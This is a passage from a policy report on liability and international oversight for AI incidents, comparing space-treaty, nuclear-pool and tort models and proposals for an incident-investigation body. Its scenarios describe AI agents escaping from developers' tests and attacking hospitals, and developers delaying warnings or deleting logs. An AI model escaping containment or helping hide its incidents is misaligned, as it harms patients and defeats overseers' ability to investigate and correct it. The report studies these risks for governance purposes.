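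Canada also argued that the satellite's trespass had violated its sovereignty. *After the Fall*, an article in a Canadian law journal, contends that the treaty ruled out this separate claim. Canada is now more lenient about minor cyber intrusions than it was about the satellite.

Cohen (1981) reported in *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* that the two governments reached a tentative agreement in November 1980 after three rounds of talks. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent. It never explicitly accepted liability. Pedrazzi (2008) knew of no other international claim under the treaty.

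### How states answer for private space companies

Cosmos 954 belonged to the Soviet government, but space law would have covered a private satellite too. The *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. Governments must authorise the companies' activities and supervise them continuously. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private activity in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow it.

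According to Pedrazzi, most lawyers read the treaty as attributing everything a private company does in space to its state. A minority think the state could escape responsibility by showing that it had supervised the company properly. If the majority's reading applied to AI, Australia would not have needed to connect OpenAI's agent with the American government after the Medicare breach.

The 1967 treaty also makes states liable for damage from objects they launch, with details set out in the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972). If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable, meaning it must pay however careful it was. It can reduce its bill only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. If one state's satellite hits another's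 in orbit, however, the victim must prove fault. The rules differ because satellite operators have chosen to take part in a risky activity and people on the ground have not. An AI treaty could similarly require proof of fault from a rival developer whose own agents were active on the same network, but not from a hospital.

More than one state can be a launching state. The term covers a state that launches an object or pays for the launch, and one whose territory or launch site is used. Each is liable for all the damage, so the victim can collect from whichever is easiest. For AI, the equivalents might be the states of the developer, the deployer and the data centre.

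Only governments can claim under the Convention, normally within a year of the damage or of learning who launched the object. Canada filed one day before its deadline. Compensation has no upper limit and should restore the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage. If negotiations haven't settled the claim after a year, either side can require a three-member commission to be set up, but its award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound. The Convention doesn't cover damage to the launching state's own citizens, who have to rely on their national courts.

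### How nuclear operators share the cost

The treaties on nuclear accidents require a company to pay first. The *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022), the main such treaty in Western Europe, makes the operator of a reactor liable on proof that an accident there caused the damage. A public authority designates the operator in advance. Victims cannot sue the company that built a faulty valve, and the operator can recover what it pays only under a contract or from an individual who meant to cause harm.

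Lawyers call this concentration of liability channelling. It tells victims whom to sue and spares insurers from covering every supplier separately. The Convention also gives a single court jurisdiction over claims and makes its judgments enforceable in other member states. Victims do not need to prove carelessness, but *Nuclear Liability* (Vasquez Maignan, 2024) points out that they still have to prove causation. That can be difficult for someone who develops cancer decades later, even though the Convention allows 30 years to bring a claim for death or injury.

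Each country must set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million, with lower minimums for less dangerous sites and for transport. The operator must hold insurance or another financial guarantee. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* explains that under a supplementary treaty, the operator's government covers damage between €700 million and €1.2 billion. The member states then contribute jointly up to a ceiling of €1.5 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*.

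Other treaties require less. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Liability Insurance Challenges* (2025) lists a minimum liability of only $5 million under the original Vienna Convention of 1963. It also notes that private insurers do not cover everything the newer treaties require, including some environmental damage, so some governments fill the gaps.

All these sums are small compared with the cost of a major accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* reports that by late 2025, people evacuated after the Fukushima disaster in Japan had received more than ¥11 trillion (roughly $70 billion) through a special compensation corporation.

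The United States relies more on its nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes a first layer of $500 million in private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer would provide about $15 billion, and the owners pay nothing toward it until an accident happens. A small surcharge brings the total above $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that total, Congress must decide whether to provide more.

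### Suing over an AI incident today

AI has no equivalent of the designated operator or the launching state. In the hospital example, the patient's family might sue the developer of the model, the security firm whose account ran the agent, or the hospital itself for poor defences. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that responsibility becomes fragmented when different companies develop, test and use a system. Each defendant can blame the others, and the family may have to sue all of them.

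Courts in the family's own country could probably hear the case, because the death happened there. European courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. But if the defendant has no assets in the family's country, the family would need a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and that court might refuse.

To prove causation, the family would have to show that the agent shut down the bed server, that the shutdown sent the ambulance elsewhere, and that the patient would have lived if the journey had been shorter. The hospital's records may establish the last two points. The first depends partly on the agent's transcript, as does any claim that the firm gave the agent careless instructions. American federal courts can order a company to produce documents for a foreign lawsuit, but they do not have to.

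American law on AI liability is still developing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. *Artificial intelligence on trial*, by Loughran and Jones, recounts that the company argued product liability did not apply because its chatbot was a service. The court rejected that argument and let the case proceed. This matters to other claimants because a product's maker can be liable for a defective design without proof of carelessness.

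Another claimant sued the developer xAI over sexual deepfakes, but did not sue the users who had requested the images. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, compares that case with the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would apply product liability to developers and make businesses liable for misusing AI systems. Congress had not settled the matter by October 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

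### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has made it easier for individuals to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, even when supplied as a cloud service, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts judging whether a product was defective can consider its cybersecurity and, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), its ability to keep learning after sale.

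Two provisions address the claimant's lack of evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that if the company refuses to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The company may still try to prove otherwise. A developer that withheld an agent's transcript would therefore start from a worse position than one that produced it.

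The directive would help the patient's family but not the hospital, because only individuals can claim. It also excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes, such as the bed server. If the developer is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative, but an agent that escaped from a foreign test would have neither. The directive, like the AI Act, probably does not cover research models that a developer never releases.

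The starting date will cause disputes too. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring a product under the new ones. Developers update their models often, so claimants may need internal records to show which version caused the harm. Parliaments must also write the directive into national law, and by June only Hungary had done so. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

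A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of the hospital's problem by easing claims based on fault, including those brought by organisations. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The hospital's claim for its own losses therefore depends on national law.

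### A $10 billion loss under each model

Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and damages hospitals, banks and factories across Europe, causing $10 billion in losses. Suppose also that the developer could find $4 billion, including insurance, before it went bankrupt. If each model covered AI and all the losses counted as damage, the results would be as follows:

| Model | What claimants must prove | Who pays | Left unpaid |
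|---|---|---|---|
| Space treaties | The damage, and that the agent caused it | The American government, in full | Nothing, if it accepts the award |
| European nuclear treaties, at their minimum | The same | The developer about $0.8 billion, its government $0.6 billion, the member states together $0.3 billion | About $8.3 billion |
| American nuclear scheme | The same | Insurers $0.5 billion, the industry pool $9.5 billion | Nothing |
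| Ordinary tort law | The same, and carelessness or a defect | The developer, up to $4 billion | At least $6 billion |

The space model would in theory give the European governments the most money, but they could not force the United States to pay. If they settled for the same share of their claim as Canada did, they would get about $5 billion. One settlement is a poor guide to future ones, but it shows that states can still bargain over the amount when liability is absolute.

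Under the European nuclear model, victims would be surer of payment but would receive only about 17% of their losses, unless national law set a higher limit. The American scheme would pay everyone. The operators of its 95 reactors would owe $100 million per reactor, well below the limit for each, although a federal court would have to approve the order of payment for a sum this large. Under ordinary tort law, claimants who proved their case would recover at most 40% of their losses, and those who could not prove carelessness or a defect would get nothing.

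### Proposals for frontier AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting the nuclear model to what it calls Critical AI Occurrences. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for these events up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. The argument for strict liability is that developers can prevent such losses most cheaply. The cap and the exclusivity would make the risk easier to insure. To keep developers careful, the cap would be well above what they could pay on their own.

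*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear energy as the closest precedent. Its model is civilian power generation, where private companies run dangerous plants. This is its reply to critics who object that nuclear weapons are a misleading comparison because, unlike AI, they are under central control. However, a reactor accident is easier to define than an AI accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which AI incidents insurance should cover and how liability should rise with severity.

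A treaty could combine the space and nuclear models. The developer's government would compensate foreign victims, then recover the money from the developer, its insurers and a pool of other developers. Victims would not have to enforce a judgment abroad, and the government would have a financial reason to supervise its companies. The United States might object because it has so many of the leading developers, but it and the Soviet Union accepted absolute liability in 1972, when they were responsible for most launches.

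### Losses too large to insure

Compulsory insurance will not work if insurers don't sell enough cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the insurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, which is 0.5% of the hypothetical loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurance company, says that cover in the billions "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth".

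Insurers worry most about many losses occurring at once. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, cites an estimate by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. However, a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at the same time. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of policy. Several large American insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard liability cover.

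Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that American law capped liability at the amount of insurance the industry could buy, and the federal government backed it. The later pool spares the industry from buying billions of dollars of cover in advance. But a pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers split the $9.5 billion equally, each would owe $1.9 billion, and a smaller one might go bankrupt because of a competitor's accident.

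A government guarantee of compensation would protect victims, but it could also make developers careless. Opponents of a liability shield argue that companies manage their risks because they may have to pay for damage. Governments could address this by charging developers for the guarantee and making them bear a large first share of any loss. The charge could be higher for companies with weak containment, though regulators would need good information to set it.

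### Open-weight models and unknown operators

Someone who attacks a hospital with ARTEX and a private copy of an open-weight model is, in practice, the operator, but the hospital may never learn who they are. If the law channelled liability to the developer, victims would know whom to sue. But the developer would have to pay for attacks it could not see or stop, and many developers would probably stop publishing models. Researchers, small companies and victims of attacks would then lose useful tools. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to analyse the July intrusion into its own systems.

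The EU directive takes a middle course. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it. The product's customers therefore have someone to sue, but the directive doesn't help the victim of an anonymous criminal.

A partial solution is a compensation fund like the ones many countries have for victims of hit-and-run drivers, which motor insurers pay for. Developers and large users of AI could finance the fund, which would pay once a victim had shown that an AI agent probably caused the harm. This may be hard to show when the attacker has the only transcript. Careful companies would also be paying for harm caused by criminals, so the fund should cover serious injury and disruption to essential services before ordinary business losses.

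Exclusive liability raises a different problem for commercial models. A security firm that typed the wrong addresses into its agent's instructions would escape liability if only the developer had to pay. The AI LEAD Act keeps both developers and deployers liable, which seems better for such cases. Victims could sue either one for the full amount, and the companies could divide the cost afterwards.

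### Liability and disclosure

Like mandatory reporting, liability can make companies less open about their accidents. If OpenAI had faced a large claim for the Medicare breach, it might have said nothing. Protecting statements to safety investigators, as aviation does, would help only after an investigation had begun.

Strict liability removes one reason for secrecy, because a company must pay for the damage it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. But it can still avoid paying if nobody connects it with the damage. The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning, even though it was absolutely liable and could not realistically deny that the satellite was its own. An AI developer that deletes its logs may have a much better chance of denying that its system was involved.

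The law could therefore make concealing an incident more expensive than disclosing it. A developer would keep the liability cap and access to the industry pool only if it warned the victim promptly and preserved the evidence. If it concealed an incident, it would face unlimited liability and have to repay the pool. The deadline for warning the victim would have to run from the first credible sign of an intrusion. Otherwise, a company could delay its warning while it investigated, as OpenAI did.

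## Proposals for a shared international body for AI incidents

Even a developer that reports its accidents promptly needs someone abroad to report them to, and no international organisation is responsible for receiving such warnings and investigating the incidents. OpenAI had to send its warning about the Medicare breach to a public inbox for security flaws. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed bodies that could fill this role, from a shared database to an organisation that could bar a country's AI products from its members' markets. All of them would struggle if the developer's government refused to hand over the evidence.

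### What existing bodies do now

The OECD comes closest to having an incident mandate. Its AI Incidents Monitor gathers reports of harm from the news media, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so it includes only incidents that journalists have covered. The Medicare breach could not have appeared there until the Australian government announced it, three months after the event. The OECD's common reporting form is voluntary, and the OECD does not investigate incidents.

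In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise existing research for governments. The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel can discuss incidents that others have documented, but it cannot demand a company's records and has no role in an emergency.

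Government AI institutes cooperate through a network that began in 2024 with ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods of testing models but have no joint mandate to investigate incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, explains that such a mandate would be awkward because developers voluntarily let the institutes test unreleased models and might stop if the institutes could also enforce rules. Regulators can enforce rules, but they often lack the technical staff to interpret what companies tell them.

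National and European reporting laws have not filled the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

### Five designs

The least powerful design is a body that only gathers facts. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The Observatory would keep a standard database of incidents and a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. It would also publish an annual report and offer model laws, but governments would make the decisions. It could adopt whistleblowing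 methods like those of the US government, which pays employees who report wrongdoing. This may be its most useful feature for incidents, because employees can reveal information that companies or governments withhold.

In December 2023 a UN advisory body of experts, appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres, listed seven functions that international AI governance should perform. One was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response, with the UN's nuclear and health agencies as possible models for reporting. Its final report, in September 2024, did not recommend an organisation to do this. It kept two weaker elements, under which the scientific panel could warn of new risks and governments could voluntarily share information about incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. The experts decided against recommending an international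 AI agency for the time being, but said that states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposes connecting national systems instead of creating a single new one. Its report recommends shared incident databases, secure channels between countries, and regular exercises. It also recommends that governments prepare emergency powers, with explicit thresholds for using them and a named leader. Participants in the related meeting did not all agree on these ideas, and some doubted that countries with different risk tolerances could run common systems.

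Few proposals go as far as joint investigation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends standard procedures for investigating together and collecting evidence across borders, and cites the Budapest Convention on cybercrime as relevant experience. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers AI that controls robots and other machines, calls for procedures that can connect an incident with whoever was responsible for the model, the hardware, the integration and any later changes. Under its proposal, countries could keep different laws as long as their investigations were compatible. The cyber attribution consortium that Davis and colleagues proposed in 2017 is still a fuller plan for naming a culprit, but it predates today's AI agents.

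The most powerful proposed body would check governments, while national regulators would continue to deal with companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country's regulation met a common standard. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued by Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also supports conditional market access.

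The designs compare as follows. "Unspecified" marks what the authors leave open:

| | Observatory (2023) | UN monitoring function (2023) | Preparedness network (2026) | Joint investigation (2026) | Certification (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Collect facts on incidents and major systems | Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Connect national reporting and response | Common procedures for investigation and evidence | Certify countries' regulation of civilian AI |
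| Trigger | Unspecified | Unspecified | Incidents that affect several countries | Misuse of AI and violations across borders | Certification, not a particular incident |
| Source of information | Standard reports, scientists, citizens, whistleblowers | Unspecified | National databases, companies, the public | Evidence that states share | Monitoring of each country's regulation |
| Right of access | Rules on access to models, with no details | Unspecified | National regulators only | Through national authorities | National regulators; direct monitoring of firms where a state wants it |
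| Power to name a culprit | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Probably national police and courts | Judges a state's regulation, not who caused an incident |
| Membership | Governments, scientific bodies, universities | All UN members | Governments and existing international bodies | Cooperating states | States, perhaps a small group at first |
| Funding | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Not in its summary of mechanisms | Not in its executive summary |
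| Sanction | Unspecified | Unspecified | Left to national regulators | Left to national law | Loss of trade in AI products and possibly chips |

Other researchers have worked on the missing triggers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers criteria that countries could share while keeping their own ways of responding. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) adds that each trigger must rely on data that someone has at that stage.

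### The calls of autumn 2026

These designs attracted little official support until AI agents began escaping from tests. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders of about 20 other countries and the European Commission endorsed it. The Call asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

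Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The proposed trigger is also poorly suited to incidents because it depends on a model's capabilities rather than on what the model has done. An attacker could shut down a hospital with a cheap open-weight model that crosses no new threshold.

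Three weeks later about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a more specific request. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set standards for containing models with hacking abilities and to keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually be public. As a first step, they want developers to keep such models off outside networks. That rule might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and other developers would have learned of the intrusion from the registry.

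Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a smaller start on 28 October, at an online meeting that Finland and Norway hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. Volunteers would agree on incident categories and what each report should contain, then test secure ways to exchange reports. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports his argument that most knowledge about frontier model safety comes from developers, although governments and businesses also see failures and near misses when they use the models.

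Wong's pilot would collect evidence that the developer does not control. A hospital could report an attack even if no law required it to, and officials could compare it with attacks elsewhere. Hospitals would still know little about the cause. The pilot may never happen. Finland and Norway promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable, and they did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted Wong's idea, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

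At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged UN members to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

### An attack that involves three countries

The Future Society observes that an incident in one country can come from a model built by a company in a second country and running on machines in a third. Suppose a company in country A builds an AI agent that runs on rented servers in country B and disables hospitals in country C, and A's government denies that anyone in A was involved.

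With an Observatory, the hospitals would file a standard report. Analysts might find that hospitals in two other countries had reported the same unusual sequence of commands, and might infer from the registry which widely used systems were capable of it. The government of C would learn that it was not the only victim, which could help it defend other hospitals. The inquiry would stop there unless an employee in A came forward, because the Observatory could not demand B's server logs or the company's transcripts.

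A joint investigation would uncover more. If it worked like the Budapest Convention, C could ask B to preserve the server's data immediately and keep it for at least 60 days while C prepared a formal request to see it. Nobody has accused B of anything, so it has little reason to refuse. The logs might lead to an account that the company in A controlled, which would make A's denial much harder to believe.

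But investigators would still need the agent's transcript, which is in A, to find out whether someone ordered the attack. The Budapest Convention lets a state refuse a request that it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security, so A could lawfully refuse. If A had not joined the Convention, it would not have to give a reason.

Of the three designs, only certification would penalise refusal. If A refused, C could ask the organisation to review A's certificate, and A's companies would risk losing foreign customers. For this to work, the standards would have to require each government to obtain and share a transcript when another member presented credible evidence. Trager and colleagues wrote about regulatory oversight in general, so states would probably need to add that duty.

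Even then, the organisation would be judging whether A had regulated the company properly. It might conclude that A had good rules and the agent had escaped anyway, so A could keep its certification while C still had no explanation. The design also covers only civilian AI, so no certificate would apply if A's intelligence service had built and run the agent. A government that had ordered the attack would also be very unlikely to disclose it.

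The last two designs would work better together. B's logs could supply the credible evidence, and A might then produce the transcript to keep its certificate. A government with something serious to hide might still prefer to lose the trade. In that case, C would not know why the agent acted, but it would have logs showing where the attack came from, and other members would have seen A refuse to explain them.

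### Where governments and developers stand

The United States has not endorsed the Call. It prefers its bilateral channel with China, and its other plans for AI incidents are mainly domestic. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which would add AI to the incident response procedures that American agencies and companies already use.

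China was also not among the signatories in September, but it has been more willing to propose institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh focus more closely on incident response in a report for the World Internet Conference, which China hosts. They recommend specialist contact points in each country, shared criteria for escalation, deadlines for responding and joint exercises. They also suggest exploring ways to trace responsibility and settle disputes across borders. Their report excludes military AI. It expressly does not represent any government's position, and it does not commit Beijing to sharing Chinese companies' records.

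European officials seem to disagree about how much is needed beyond existing rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed the Call. According to Report, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Von der Leyen's position is more convincing on incidents, because the Act probably does not cover unreleased research models and cannot oblige a foreign government to help.

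Smaller states have the most to gain, because they have few frontier developers and depend on records held elsewhere. The Call's early supporters included Kenya, Moldova and Singapore, as well as Australia, which had just learned of the Medicare breach. Eleven more countries had joined by late October, including France, Switzerland and Sierra Leone, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Britain, Japan and India were not among the original signatories. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker his own global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20.

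OpenAI has supported an international body since well before its agents' escapes became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, as Just Security reports. In May the company backed a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A developer gives up little by supporting such a body until somebody proposes giving foreign investigators its transcripts. The industry is also divided on whether to slow down, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

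### Secrecy, vetoes, capture and duplication

Companies have reasons to keep incidents to themselves even when no trade secrets are involved. The organisers of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, once hoped that companies would contribute records to a shared system. Eight years later, this has not happened on the scale the organisers wanted. They point out that claimants need a record of harm to sue.

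The Future Society suggests using trusted intermediaries, like the centres through which banks and energy companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. An intermediary would receive the full report and pass on a version without the company's name. This would help other developers fix the same fault, but a victim trying to find out who attacked it needs the name. The intermediary would therefore have to keep the original report and the evidence, and release them when the victim's government showed that an attack had taken place.

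Trager and colleagues would rely on national regulators for model weights and other trade secrets, so no foreign inspector would need to enter a developer's offices. Governments with frontier developers are much more likely to accept this than international inspections. But it leaves the evidence with the accused government, which is why the three-country inquiry stalled.

A veto ended the UN's joint investigation in Syria, and vetoes could also block enforcement by an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but the Council decides whether to act, and the United States and China can each block it. Enforcement through market access avoids this problem because each member applies the rules under its own trade law, without a vote, though a powerful country can still threaten to retaliate.

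Large states could also dominate a body without a formal veto. They have most of the experts and computing power, and under OpenAI's proposal one of them, the United States, would lead the body. A small country might reasonably doubt that such a body would investigate an American company as thoroughly as a Chinese one. Trager and colleagues would give board seats to states with and without frontier developers, and to technical experts and civil society. They also warn that states might use monitoring to obtain other countries' technology. A balanced board would help prevent open bias, but it could not make up for a shortage of independent experts.

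Some governments worry that a new body would duplicate existing work. When the Security Council discussed AI in September, many members said that the Council should not intrude on other UN agencies' work, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that already helps countries set up teams to respond to computer emergencies, extend that work to AI incidents.

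This makes sense for sending warnings, since those teams already know how to reach one another. It makes less sense for investigations, because no international body now has the power to obtain a transcript or the job of working out why an agent acted. A new investigative body would therefore duplicate little existing work.

### Starting with a small coalition

If an international body is not set up until the United States and China support it, it may take a long time to create. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Just Security warns against repeating the delay in creating the International Atomic Energy Agency, though it overstates that delay as a decade of ratification. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957. Even four years is long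 enough for AI developers to replace their models several times.

Governments have moved faster when they started with a small group. IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up after the 1973 oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The Task Force began in 1989 with 16 members and no treaty. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, partly because banks treat countries on its blacklist with suspicion. It is one of the models for Trager and colleagues' certification plan, and they too suggest that a small group could begin and admit others later.

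A coalition's ability to put pressure on a non-member depends on how much the coalition buys from that non-member's developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers of a non-member, A, earn $40 billion a year abroad, and that A would accept a loss of up to $6 billion to keep a damaging transcript secret. If the coalition accounts for 10% of those sales, even a complete ban would cost A only $4 billion, so A would refuse to hand over the transcript. At 20%, the ban would cost $8 billion, and A should hand it over if it is sure the members will act.

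If A thinks there is only an even chance that members will impose the ban, the expected loss falls to $4 billion and A will again refuse. The coalition would then need more than 30% of the sales. This is a good reason to make members write the trade restrictions into national law before they receive a certificate, as Trager and colleagues also suggest. The ban would then take effect in a crisis unless members acted together to stop it.

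A ban would also hurt the coalition, whose hospitals and businesses may depend on A's models and could take months to replace them. Members might be more willing to carry out a narrower penalty, such as excluding A's developers from new government contracts, but that penalty would hurt A less.

A coalition without the United States or China would have access to transcripts from few frontier developers, but it could do useful work before it had any power over outsiders. Its members could begin by adopting Wong's common categories, naming contact points, and passing laws that require data centres on their territory to preserve logs when another member reports an attack. If B belonged to the coalition, C would have the server's records even though A had never joined. Members could also require developers selling models to their hospitals to agree by contract to preserve transcripts and show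 them to an investigator after a serious incident. Such contracts would not cover an agent that escaped from a foreign test, because the hospital would have no contract with the agent's developer.
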